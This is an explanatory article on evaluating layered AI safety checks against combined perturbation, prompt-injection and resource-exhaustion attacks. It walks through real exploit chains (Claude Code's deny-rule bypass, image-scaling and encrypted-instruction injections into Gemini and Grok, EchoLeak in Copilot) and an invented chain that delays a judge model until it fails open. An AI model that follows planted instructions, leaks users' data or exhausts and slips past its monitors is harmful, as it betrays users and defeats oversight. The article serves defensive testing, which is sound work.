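# Testing layered AI defences against combined attacks

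## The three kinds of attack and the layers meant to stop them

Many AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, may open files, search the web, send messages or move money for its user. Developers protect such a system with a series of safety checks, so that a later check may stop a harmful request that an earlier one missed. Each check is a layer, and a system's layers, in the order they run, form its stack.

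Security engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it is older than AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear power, where safety depends on reliable normal operation and also on surveillance and emergency plans in case normal operation fails. AI systems also face attackers, who can use an input in three broad ways. They can disguise it, plant an instruction in it, or use it to overload the system.

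### Three kinds of attack

Input perturbation is a change to text, an image or audio that alters how a model or a check interprets it, often without a person noticing. Researchers usually call this attack evasion, and they demonstrated it against spam filters as early as 2004. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake log-in pages that thieves use to collect passwords. The detector passed images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. The count leaves out any altered page that the detector confidently accepted, so it is weak evidence of how often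 the attack worked. Input perturbation leaves the detector running but threatens the correctness of its output.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. In the indirect form, the injected text sits in content that the system fetches, such as a web page or an attachment, and the person harmed is often the user who asked for help. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a malicious message that can make a model inside an email program forward the user's private mail to the attacker.

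Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the two because an injected instruction may make the model do something no policy forbids, such as forwarding an email, that the user never wanted. They therefore list "agency control" as a separate security objective, alongside integrity and availability. It requires that the model not exceed the user's intent, its permissions or the organisation's policy when it acts.

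Resource exhaustion attacks threaten a system's availability by making it spend so much computing, time or money that it slows, stops or becomes too expensive to run. SC Media reported a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a poisoned source kept suggesting further topics for an AI research assistant to look up. With no limit on its budget or on how far it could follow these leads, the assistant made 500 calls to its search tool, at a simulated cost of $10. A version with limits stopped after one call, at a simulated cost of $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call cap and the price per call for the demonstration, so the difference in cost is illustrative. The company had not yet seen this particular attack in real use.

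Research on resource consumption attacks is newer, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) still calls it an emerging area. Practitioners have begun to take these attacks more seriously. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place in its 2025 ranking of LLM application risks to sixth in 2026. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

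The three classes overlap. An injected instruction can make a model carry out a long and pointless task before it answers, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as an attack on availability. Injection can also use perturbation, as in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's example of an instruction planted in a document. It uses unusual characters to evade filters, then gets the model to call a tool that has more permissions than it needs. They consider many real attacks to be combinations like this, and conclude that defences built against single attacks rarely work well together.

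### The layers in the order a request meets them

The first layer is usually an input filter, which checks material before the main model uses it. The filter is often a classifier, a model trained to sort material into categories such as harmless and malicious. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If every item is malicious, the system refuses to answer; if only some are, it drops those and answers from the rest. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, inspects files, web responses and command results, and when something looks malicious, it instead adds a warning telling the main model to distrust the content.

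The next layer is the main model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions buried in documents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, reports that such training lowered the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini models without making the models less efficient at routine work, though he gives no figures. Google also surrounds outside content with reminders for the model to stay on the user's task.

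*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that the training and the reminders form a single layer. It compares a language model to a doughnut, one slice of protection with one hole in it. Careful prompts and further training shrink the hole but don't add a second slice, and nobody has yet found a way to close the hole completely.

Once the model proposes an action, a rule layer can check it. Rules are ordinary software and give the same result every time for the same input. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a layer with 174 rules, each of which is a text pattern. The software compares the proposed action with these patterns and returns allow, warn, block or review. Google's rules also govern which tools may run after which, and they make the assistant ask the user before risky steps such as deleting a calendar event. Engineers can change a rule by editing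 a configuration file, so according to Gavish this layer responds fastest to a newly discovered attack. The weakness, Yang notes, is that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or proposed actions. An LLM judge is a guard model that is itself a language model and returns a written verdict, often after reasoning. It can catch things that a fixed pattern cannot express. In Chrome, Google has a second model vet the browsing agent's actions and keeps untrusted web content away from that model. Anthropic also uses an automated check on actions in Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the check as an optional compromise between asking the user about every step and asking about none. By October 2026, according to an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the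 company was about to make it the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic says that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Automated checks like this are taking over work that users used to do by hand, so what they miss matters more.

An output filter checks what the system is about to show or send. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and doesn't display images from outside addresses, because an attacker can use the request for such an image to send out private data.

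Spending and rate limits come last in this list, but in practice they apply to the whole run. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends caps on input size, quotas per user, timeouts and limits on queued actions. Limiting single requests is not enough, because each request can stay within its budget while the total climbs. In a long session the model rereads everything that came before, and OWASP's 2026 document, which SC Media quotes, puts the cost of a turn at about $0.001 at the start and $0.50 by the hundredth. Forcepoint therefore recommends a ceiling for the whole run and an automatic "circuit breaker" that ends a run when it passes a set number of steps. Developers also have to decide whether the ceiling includes calls to guard models, which also cost money.

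### An invented email assistant

Suppose a small company uses an assistant that reads email and attachments, sends messages and makes payments. The example is invented, but the assistant's parts resemble those that Google and Anthropic describe. Besides its main model's training, the assistant has three layers of defence: an input classifier, a rule layer that restricts actions, and an LLM judge that approves or blocks each action before it happens.

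In normal use, a supplier sends an invoice as an email attachment. The classifier finds nothing wrong with the email or the attachment. The main model reads the invoice and proposes a payment. The rule layer checks the payment against fixed conditions, such as a maximum amount and a list of blocked recipients. The judge then assesses whether the payment fits what the user asked for. If it approves, the money leaves the account.

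An attacker can use the three kinds of attack separately or combine them in one email, with each aimed at a different layer. They could alter a scanned invoice so that the classifier no longer recognises the text on it, and that text could be an instruction to pay a different account. The email could also include an attachment that takes so much work to assess that the judge needs minutes instead of the usual seconds.

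### Why two layers should beat one, and when they do not

Suppose the company tests its classifier and its judge separately on 1,000 malicious emails. The miss rate of a layer is the share of harmful cases that it fails to stop, and here each layer misses 10%. The standard argument for layering runs as follows. The classifier lets 100 of the 1,000 emails through. The judge then misses 10% of those 100, which leaves 10. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer fails to stop, is 1%:

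joint miss rate = 10% × 10% = 1%

Yang calls this the "multiplication argument" and applies it to two measured layers. If a rule layer misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge misses 10.5%, together they should miss about 1.4%. Adding more layers increases the predicted gain. Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases, which would make them far safer than the single technique.

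The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, that every layer finishes its work, and that no layer changes another's behaviour. The following sections test these assumptions.

Applying the judge's 10% miss rate to the 100 emails that the classifier missed assumes that the two layers fail independently. The company measured that rate on all 1,000 emails, and the 100 that fooled the classifier may well be harder for the judge too. If the judge misses half of them, the joint miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of them, the joint rate is 10% and the second layer has added nothing. The same calculation applies to methods for aligning AI systems. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that always fail together still fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single good technique.

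Current advice often calls for independent layers without explaining how to check that they are independent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers". Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, warn that detection models may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. Chrome tries to build in some independence by using a judge that never reads the web page, so the page cannot address it directly. The separation is incomplete, however, because the judge sees the proposed action, which the main model wrote after reading the page. Yang's measurements support the multiplication argument for one kind of pair and contradict it for another.

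The second assumption is that each check has enough time and money to finish. A miss rate normally describes completed checks, but a judge that runs out of time returns no verdict. The system must then either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Suppose the assistant fails open and an attacker can make the judge time out on a fifth of the malicious emails, whether or not the classifier caught them. The judge now misses that fifth and 10% of the rest, 28% in all, so the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 2.8%. If the attacker can cause a timeout every time, the joint miss rate rises to 10%, because only the classifier is still working. Failing closed avoids those misses, but the same timeouts can then hold up the company's legitimate payments, which damages availability instead.

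The last assumption is easy to overlook because some layers change others on purpose. The warning that Claude Code adds to suspicious content works only by changing how the main model reads it. Layers can also affect each other by accident. A classifier that deletes a suspicious paragraph from an email may also delete the evidence the judge needed to recognise a fraudulent payment, in which case the judge's miss rate, measured on complete emails, no longer applies. Tests of single layers cannot reveal this. Google's method comes closer. Gavish describes simulated attacks on whole products such as Gmail and Docs, which the company runs once with a given defence switched on and once with it off. The difference between the two runs includes the defence's effects on other layers.

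## Recording what each layer sees, costs and does when it fails

A layer's measured miss rate is a good guide only if the layer reads what the main model reads and has time to finish. An evaluator can check both conditions before running any attack by keeping a record for each layer. The record gives the exact input the layer reads, the longest input it accepts, its position in the stack, how often it runs in one task, and the time and tokens each call takes. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and language model providers usually charge by the token.) It also lists anything the layer shares with other layers, and what happens when the layer runs out of time, receives too much text or hits an error.

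Recording the exact input as "the email" is too vague, because the classifier may receive an email without its attachments, or only the latest message in a long thread. The evaluator should therefore take this entry from a log of what the program sent to the layer.

What a layer sees also depends on how developers configure it, so a list of the product's features isn't enough. Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI agents, can check content at four points: the user's request, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. Developers can assign one set of checks to a model and another to an agent built on it. According to Microsoft, the agent's set then completely replaces the model's. In the company's example, the agent's set looks for violent content only in requests and final answers, so nothing scans tool calls or tool responses for it. If a developer set up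 the check for planted instructions the same way, and the agent opened attachments with a tool, the text in those attachments would reach the main model unscanned.

Here is a record for the invented email assistant as it handles one email with an invoice attached. All the figures are invented.

| | Input classifier | Main model | Rule layer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Before the main model | After the classifier | After each proposed action | After the rule layer |
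| Exact input | Email and attachment text; scans shrunk to 800 pixels wide | User's request, email and attachment; scans up to 1,600 pixels wide | Proposed action, with recipient and amount | User's request, proposed action, email and attachment |
| Length limit | 2,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 10,000 characters | 20,000 tokens |
| Calls per task | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Time per call | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 3 seconds |
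| Tokens per call | 500 | 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Shared resources | None | Provider account, with the judge | None | Provider account, with the main model |
| On timeout | Content passes after 1 second | Task stops after 60 seconds | Action blocked after 1 second | Action goes ahead after 10 seconds |
| Input too long | Reads the first 2,000 tokens | Drops the oldest messages | Blocks the action | Cuts the end of the attachment |
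| On error | Content passes | Task stops | Blocks the action | Action goes ahead |

The assistant proposes three actions in this task: opening the attachment, paying the invoice and sending a confirmation. The whole task takes about 25 seconds and 34,000 tokens. The judge accounts for 9 of those seconds and 9,000 of those tokens, and both figures grow with the number of actions the main model proposes. An email that led to 30 actions would require 30 calls to the judge, taking 90 seconds and 90,000 tokens.

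The shared account is a less obvious problem. Providers limit how many tokens an account can use per minute, so a few long tasks could use up the allowance and delay the judge. After ten seconds the assistant would stop waiting and carry out the action without the judge's verdict. Shared timers can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code lists a fault from April in which a message for one tool call could silently switch off the timer monitoring another. That timer handled tools that had stopped responding, but a safety check could depend on a shared timer too.

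The evaluator should fill in the last three rows by switching the judge off, delaying its reply, and sending it a harmless document that is too long, because documentation can be wrong about failures. *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a repair to hooks, which are programs that users attach to Claude Code and that can block an action. Some hooks had failed to block as documented when their output was in the wrong format. A mistake in a settings file can have wider effects, because Claude Code may then ignore every permission rule in the file. Anthropic added a warning about this to one version of Claude Code in April. The evaluator also needs to repeat these experiments after updates, since the July release that repaired the hooks contained 47 changes, nine of them related to security.

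### When a check and the model read different versions

A check can approve one version of the content while the main model acts on another. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 2,000 tokens of a supplier's 5,000-token attachment and finds nothing wrong, and the main model then reads all of it. The classifier never receives an instruction on the last page, so better training wouldn't help it catch that instruction. A miss rate measured on short emails wouldn't reveal the problem.

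Images can cause the same mismatch. The classifier receives a scanned invoice at 800 pixels wide, while the main model receives it at up to 1,600. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so small print may be illegible in the classifier's copy but clear in the main model's.

The order of steps also matters, because an attachment may be compressed or may store its text as numeric codes. If a tool decodes the file after the classifier has run, the main model reads text that the classifier checked only in encoded form. The company would need to run the classifier again on the decoded text.

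Some checks cover only part of a conversation by design. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a filter in the Azure OpenAI service that looked for harmful content in the user's latest message. An optional check for indirect prompt injection covered documents only if the developer had tagged them as documents, so it would not have covered an email pasted into the prompt without the tag.

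A check and the program it protects can interpret the same characters differently. Claude Code analyses commands before passing them to the shell, the program that runs them. Ishikawa lists a July 2026 repair for a type of command that the analyser and the shell had read differently; the check now fails closed for these commands. In another case, the analyser had treated part of a command as plain text with no effect, and Claude Code now asks the user to approve such commands. For checks like these, the record should include both the input and the program that interprets it.

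The surest fix is to check content in the final form that the model or tool will use. The company could split a long attachment into overlapping pieces and run the classifier on each. The overlap makes the classifier less likely to miss an instruction that falls across a boundary. Three pieces would cover the 5,000-token attachment, raising the classifier's calls for the task from two to four. That adds only about 0.2 seconds, but doing the same with the judge would add several seconds to every action.

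### When the system skips a check

A layer fails open if the system lets a request through when the layer cannot finish, and fails closed if the system blocks the request instead. In one commercial product a check can be skipped because of time, and in another because of quantity.

Azure OpenAI runs both prompts and answers through its content filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time", the request completes without filtering and returns status code 200, the same code as for an answer that passed the filter. The only sign of the failure is an error message inside the filter results, which developers have to look for. Microsoft described the same behaviour in October 2024, so it appears to be a lasting design choice.

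Azure's filter therefore fails open but returns an error message. Developers can make their own application fail closed by checking for that message before showing each answer. This is harder if the application streams its answers, because the user sees the first segments before the model has finished writing. The overview gives no time limit for the filter. It also doesn't report how often answers go unfiltered, so a company that uses the service would have to count the error messages in its own logs.

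The Claude Code case involved deny rules, which users write to stop the assistant from running certain commands. One line can join many commands together, so the program splits the line and compares each part with the rules. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* explains that the security company Adversa studied this check after Claude Code's source code leaked. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reported that when a line had more than 50 parts, the program stopped checking them individually and asked the user for permission instead. Anthropic's engineers had added the limit because analysing very long lines made the interface freeze. A comment in the code described asking as the safe default, on the grounds that legitimate commands don't have so many parts.

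That is reasonable for commands that people type, but in Claude Code a model writes the commands, and a file in a downloaded project can influence what it writes. Adversa tested the limit with a rule that banned a common tool for sending data over the internet. Claude Code refused to run the tool on its own line. When the tool was part of a line that exceeded the limit, Claude Code asked the user whether to proceed, and a user who agreed would have run a command that their own rule banned.

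Adversa's report overstates some of this. It calls the bypass silent, but in Adversa's own test the user was told that there were too many parts to check, though not that a rule was involved. Adversa also blames the cost of tokens, yet it describes comparing commands with deny rules as cheap, and the problem it cites from Anthropic's internal records is that the interface froze. Adversa is right that asking a person offers little protection when nobody is there to answer. It says that some automated setups approve such questions by default, though its published test had a user present. When Ishikawa ran a later version of Claude Code without a user present, it did not make a file change that no rule had approved. The outcome may depend on the setup, so an evaluator should test the one in use.

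Adversa suggested blocking any line that exceeds the limit, but preferred a fix that keeps the program fast. The program would first check every part of the line against the deny rules, which takes little work, and apply the limit only to the slower analysis that follows. Newer Anthropic code already checked the deny rules first, but the public version did not use it.

It is less clear what Anthropic repaired, and when. Adversa dated its report April 2, 2026, and added two days later that version 2.1.90, which Anthropic dates to April 1, had "seemingly fixed" the fault. Adversa cites an entry in the release notes *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* about deny rules that weakened when the program could not parse a command. But that entry appears among repairs for PowerShell, a Windows shell, while Adversa had found the fault in the code for a different shell, Bash, so the entry alone doesn't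 confirm that Anthropic repaired the fault Adversa reported.

On April 9 and 10, Anthropic released fixes for two related faults that could also turn a deny rule into a permission prompt. By July, according to Ishikawa, Claude Code always prompted the user before running a command longer than 10,000 characters. An evaluator should check that a deny rule still overrides this prompt.

### Choosing what happens when a check cannot finish

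Developers can increasingly choose what a layer does when it fails. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a user's permission and lets the assistant continue its turn. It also let developers who attach their own checks block an action when a check fails, where the action would otherwise go ahead.

The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, given that the check did not finish. Let *H* be the cost of letting a harmful request through and *D* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

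p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (H + D)

Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the invented company $5,000, and holding up a genuine one costs $10 of an employee's time. Failing closed is then cheaper if more than 0.2% of the unchecked payments are fraudulent. Now suppose blocking a harmless web page costs $1, and an unchecked malicious page costs $2 on average because later layers usually stop the resulting attack. Failing closed is then cheaper only if more than a third of the unchecked pages are malicious.

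The value of *p* should be the share of malicious requests among those that time out, which may be much higher than the share among all requests because attackers may be able to cause timeouts. Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the judge times out on 20% of fraudulent requests and 0.1% of genuine ones. About one in six of the requests that time out is then fraudulent. That is far above the 0.2% threshold for payments, so they should fail closed, even though the overall share of 0.1% is below the threshold. If the figure for web pages were equally high, it would still be below their threshold of a third, so reading them could fail open.

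Reading an unchecked page does little harm only if the later layers work. In the record above, the classifier and the judge both fail open, so an email that made both time out could plant an instruction and trigger a payment, provided the payment satisfied the fixed rules. Reading can also do harm directly, because a main model that writes the web address itself can put private data in it and so send that data to whoever runs the site. The company should treat such a request as sending a message.

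A single timeout entry for the judge is therefore too coarse. If the judge times out, the assistant could still open an attachment, with a warning to the main model that the decision is unchecked. It could save an outgoing message as a draft and hold a payment until the judge finishes or an employee approves it.

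## Building tests that combine attacks

The record of the email assistant shows several weaknesses that an attacker could use one after another. Testing each weakness separately might show little harm from any of them.

### How one attack prepares the next

Suppose an attacker emails the company a scanned invoice containing an instruction in small print, which the main model can read but the classifier can't. The instruction gives the main model a long, pointless task that uses up the minute's token allowance the model shares with the judge. The main model then proposes a payment to the attacker. The judge has to wait for more tokens, its ten-second limit runs out, and the payment goes through.

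Each link in this chain needs a condition to hold, and at least one layer could break it.

| Link | Condition that must hold | Layer that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The altered scan carries an instruction past the classifier | The main model can read the print and the classifier can't | A classifier that reads the same image as the main model |
| The instruction makes the main model do costly work | The main model acts on the instruction, and no limit stops it | Training to ignore planted instructions, or a spending limit for the whole run |
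| The work delays the judge | The judge shares the main model's allowance and waits more than ten seconds | A separate allowance for the judge |
| The payment goes ahead unchecked | The judge fails open, and the payment satisfies the fixed rules | A judge that fails closed for payments, or a rule that allows only known recipients |

The conditions can conflict, so more load doesn't always help the attacker. The assistant abandons a task when a call to the main model takes more than 60 seconds. A delay of 20 seconds per call would disable the judge but leave the main model running, while a delay of 70 seconds would stop both the attack and the company's legitimate work.

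The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the rates for its links, but the evaluator has to measure each rate in runs where the earlier links held. Suppose the classifier misses the instruction in 60% of runs, the main model does the costly work and proposes the payment in half of those, and the judge then times out half the time. The chain succeeds in 15% of runs:

60% × 50% × 50% = 15%

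The judge might time out on only 0.1% of ordinary payments. Using that rate in the calculation would give 0.03%, which is 500 times too low, because ordinary payments don't arrive just after something has used up the allowance.

An evaluator can also start in the middle of the chain. If the classifier currently catches every test instruction, the layers behind it go untested. Switching it off for some runs shows what would happen if an attacker got past it. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to AI systems that probe networks for weaknesses, gives a reason to test every link: a guard that protects an agent's stored memory, for example, won't stop an attack built from a sequence of tool calls.

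### Getting an instruction past a check

Many commercial products shrink large images before passing them to a model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated the first link on such products. Researchers at the security company altered images so that text invisible at full size appeared once the product shrank them. A person or filter checking the original image would find nothing to object to. Shrinking had the opposite effect on the invoice, where it hid the small print.

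In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which sent data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. Two later safeguards were missing. The user saw no preview of the shrunken image, and the default settings for the connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, approved every tool call without the user's confirmation. The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on several other products. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one.

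Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, or at least showing users what the model will see. Both steps deal only with images. Requiring the user's approval for sensitive tool calls would also stop instructions that arrive another way, and the company considers such general safeguards the strongest defence. Trail of Bits had to tailor its attack images to the resizing software in each product, so a product that passes a test with ready-made images may still be vulnerable.

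Encryption can hide an instruction more thoroughly. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker puts encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them on a web page, and the user asks Grok to summarise the page. An input filter reads text but doesn't run programs, so it can't recover the instructions. Grok decrypted them in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and then treated the result as its own output. It then opened a web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in the conversation.

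The filter failed because the instruction wasn't yet readable when the filter ran. The main model then trusted the decrypted text, and no rule stopped the outgoing request. Such a rule wouldn't depend on interpreting the instruction. It could require the user's approval before the assistant contacts a new destination, which is one of the fixes Adversa AI proposes. When no user is present, Adversa AI recommends that the system block the request.

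Adversa reported the attack to xAI on June 3, 2026, and could still reproduce it on August 19. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) relies on Adversa's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Adversa sells a product that it says stops such attacks on coding agents. Its report gives no success rates and doesn't show whether a weaker encoding would also have bypassed Grok's filters. Without comparing the encrypted instruction with the same instruction in plain text, nobody can tell how much the encryption contributed.

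A related attack on Google's Gemini, which made the model produce forbidden content, worked much less often by August than in June. Adversa couldn't say whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both. An evaluator who records the version of every layer has a better chance of explaining such a change.

### Several controls failing in sequence

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows a longer chain. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which doesn't require the victim to click anything. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the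 instructions and leak the documents' contents.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. Microsoft had a classifier for planted instructions, but it let the email through because the text read like an ordinary request to the employee. The instructions told Copilot to put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A second control removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. At this point the attacker could already steal the data if the employee clicked the link.

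To remove the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which the program displaying the answer tries to load automatically. A third control, a list of sites from which the program may load images, blocked the image. The researchers got around it with a Microsoft service that was on the list and would fetch an outside address when asked. The third control worked as written, but its list allowed a service that could reach sites outside the list.

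The chain would have broken if Copilot had left outside email out of its answers to questions about internal files, or if the link filter had covered every form of link. A stricter list of image sites would have done less, since the employee might still have clicked a link. An evaluator who counted only zero-click thefts would wrongly score the stricter list as a complete success.

Aim Labs, which found the EchoLeak flaw, built a working attack in January 2025. Microsoft fully fixed the flaw in May, before the details became public in June, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says Aim Labs gave Microsoft several attack chains based on the same vulnerability. This is a reason to retest the whole system after a repair, not just the route the repair closed. Reddy and Gujral list the defences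 they expect to stop each step of the attack, but they ran no experiments, so these expectations still need to be tested.

A similar case followed in 2026, when Taler, of the security company Varonis, described SearchLeak, a chain in Copilot's enterprise search tool that combined a new form of prompt injection with two familiar kinds of web flaw. He noted that each flaw might seem manageable on its own. Together they let an attacker steal emails and security codes after a single click. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft has fixed the chain. Varonis rated it critical, while Microsoft rated it medium (6.5), partly because the victim had to click.

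One of the web flaws was a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The Next Web reports that it was in the software that cleans web content. Load changes how long processes take, so a fault like this may be easier or harder to exploit on a busy system. That is one reason to test a chain both with and without overload, even when the original attack didn't involve overload.

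### Planting work that slows the system

In the second link, a planted instruction makes the system do costly work. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. Users often can't see this working, but whoever runs the application pays for its tokens. The researchers planted puzzles in text that a model would retrieve to answer a question. The puzzles had many small steps that the model could check, so the model worked at length and still gave the user a normal answer.

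The largest increase came from OpenAI's o1 model on questions about short Wikipedia passages. Its average number of reasoning tokens rose 46-fold, from about 160 to 7,440, and it still answered every question correctly. The model used roughly 7,000 extra tokens on a harder set of factual questions too, but the increase was only 13-fold because those questions took more reasoning to begin with.

The increases were smaller in coding agents. Claude Code used up to 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens, OpenAI's Codex up to 4.3 times, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, up to 12.7 times. The paper's abstract gives 17 times for coding agents, but that figure doesn't appear in its detailed results. Counting only reasoning tokens can miss much of the extra output. In Claude Code's worst case, its other output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, and the paper notes that agents wrote extra files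 to solve the planted puzzle. All the finished programs still passed their tests, so checking the final product would not have revealed a problem.

OverThink plants its puzzle in one piece of text, and the model's limit on the length of a single response caps the damage. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets around that cap. It assumes that the attacker controls a tool the agent has a legitimate reason to use. The tool's text makes the agent call the tool repeatedly and write a long message each time, and the tool returns the correct result only after the last call. If one response can contain at most *M* tokens, *n* calls can produce up to *n* × *M*.

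The researchers tried this on six models with two sets of tool-using tasks. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, about 658 times as many. The claim that the attack can raise the cost of a query 658 times comes from this result, though the figure counts tokens rather than money.

The amplification factor is a poor guide to the load on the system. It is the resource use or delay under attack divided by the same measure on a comparable harmless input, so it is largest where the harmless input uses the least resources or time. Mistral Large produced 57,255 tokens under attack, the lowest total in any of the twelve combinations of model and task set. The model with the smallest factor, about 66, produced 85,037 tokens under attack. Whether a later check runs out of time depends on the total, so an evaluator should report the total as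 well as the factor.

Existing checks did badly against planted work, although the two papers report different results for OverThink. Kumar and colleagues tried three guard products, including Meta's Llama Guard, and none flagged OverThink. Zhou and colleagues found that a later version of Llama Guard often flagged OverThink but flagged their own attack less than 3% of the time. They also gave the guard the full record of the interaction and put the puzzle in the user's request instead of a retrieved document. A guard that sees the model working through an irrelevant puzzle has more evidence of an attack than one that sees only the text containing the puzzle.

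Reviewing the full record didn't reveal the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because each call looked like normal tool use and there was no unsafe content for the guards to detect. Limits on tokens and calls capped the resources the attack could use, but it usually adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. A limit therefore breaks the attack chain only if it leaves enough capacity for later checks.

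Kumar and colleagues also had a second model filter the retrieved text and keep only what was relevant to the question. When the puzzle had been worked into the surrounding text, the filter brought the amount of reasoning back to about normal. It also removed facts that the main model needed, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). In the same results, accuracy was 100% under attack with no defence and 60% with no attack at all, which suggests that the sample was small. The results show that the filter can reduce accuracy, but they don't reliably measure by how much.

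### Whether the load reaches a later check

There is least evidence for the third link, in which the extra work weakens a later check. Zhou and colleagues measured something close to it by running a fixed, harmless workload on the same machines as the attack and recording its speed. The speed fell by about half on average, and in one case from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. They tested OverThink in the same way and found a much smaller effect, which they call negligible, though in one case the speed fell by about a fifth.

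None of these workloads was a safety check, but suppose the email assistant's judge ran on the same machines and slowed down by the same proportion. Its usual three seconds would become about six on average, or eight and a half in the worst case. Both are under the ten-second limit, so the judge would still return its verdict. Making it time out would take a heavier attack, a longer queue or a shorter limit. The experiments also used a simulated agent, with 25 queries running at once on eight powerful processors. A small company's system might slow down much more or hardly at all.

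The load can spread to the judge through slower machines, but the judge could also lose its share of a token allowance, as in the invented attack, or receive so much extra text that it takes longer to read. An attacker can also aim resource-intensive material at the judge without involving the main model. These problems need different repairs, so the evaluator's log should record how long the judge waited before it started and how long it then worked.

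### Switching each attack on and off

The published evidence covers pairs of attacks. Trail of Bits and Adversa combined a disguised input with an instruction, while OverThink and *Beyond Max Tokens* combined planted text with overload. A search of research preprints found no study that tested all three kinds together, so a company that wants to know how the three combine in its own system will have to test them itself.

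The simplest design switches each kind of attack on or off separately, which gives eight conditions. In every condition the evaluator measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. For the email assistant, the goal is a payment that the user didn't ask for.

Consider two attacks first, an injection (A) and overload (B). Let *y_A* be the success rate with only the injection, *y_B* the rate with only overload, *y_AB* the rate with both and *y_0* the rate with neither. The interaction is the part of the combined result that the separate effects don't account for:

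interaction = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y_0

The formula adds the last term because *y_A* and *y_B* each include anything that would have happened without an attack, and subtracting both removes that amount twice.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of runs with the injection alone, 0% with overload alone, 40% with both, and 0% with neither. The interaction is 40 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 30 percentage points. Separate tests would have suggested a risk of about 10%, a quarter of the actual 40%.

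With 100 runs in each condition, some of this difference could be due to chance. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment, is

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0 + 0) / 100] ≈ 0.057

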